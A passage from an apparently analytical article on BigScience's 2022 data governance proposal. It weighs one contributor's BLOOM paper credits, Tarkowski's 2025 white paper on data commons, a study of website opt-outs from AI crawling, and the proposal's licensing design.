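Her two listings in the BLOOM paper add little to this. Le Scao and colleagues put everyone who wrote the governance or ROOTS paper under "Dataset", so she would have appeared there whatever her share of the work. "Broader Impacts" includes the people who wrote the charter, and her work on it would be enough to explain that listing. She is not among the "Major Contributors", who were essential to BLOOM or spent more than a fifth of their time on BigScience, so she probably spent less time than that on the project.

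### Later work on the same problem

In *Data Governance in Open Source AI*, a white paper based on an expert workshop in Paris, Tarkowski (2025) calls BigScience "an excellent example" of an effort to build datasets responsibly and inclusively. Tarkowski argues for data commons, in which people share data under rules that protect those with a stake in it, and for giving communities and custodians a larger role. These aims are close to those of the 2022 proposal, but the praise for BigScience's work on datasets is not evidence that anyone adopted the Data Stewardship Organization. Tarkowski also notes that few frameworks for data commons have succeeded in practice, and that even fewer have grown to a large scale.

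Tarkowski cites a 2024 study by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that audits AI datasets, which found a significant rise in website owners opting out of AI crawling. Owners can do this without a lawyer or a new international body. But opting out doesn't affect text that developers already have, and it gives no direct control to people whose words appear on someone else's site. If enough owners opt out, the remaining text may also become less representative.

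Tarkowski argues that data commons need relatively simple, standard mechanisms to succeed, like those that helped open-source software spread. The 2022 proposal included a standard licence, but it also let providers write their own and relied on a central body to make the different licences work together. This gave communities more control over their data but required much more legal work, which may have made the proposal harder for other projects to adopt.
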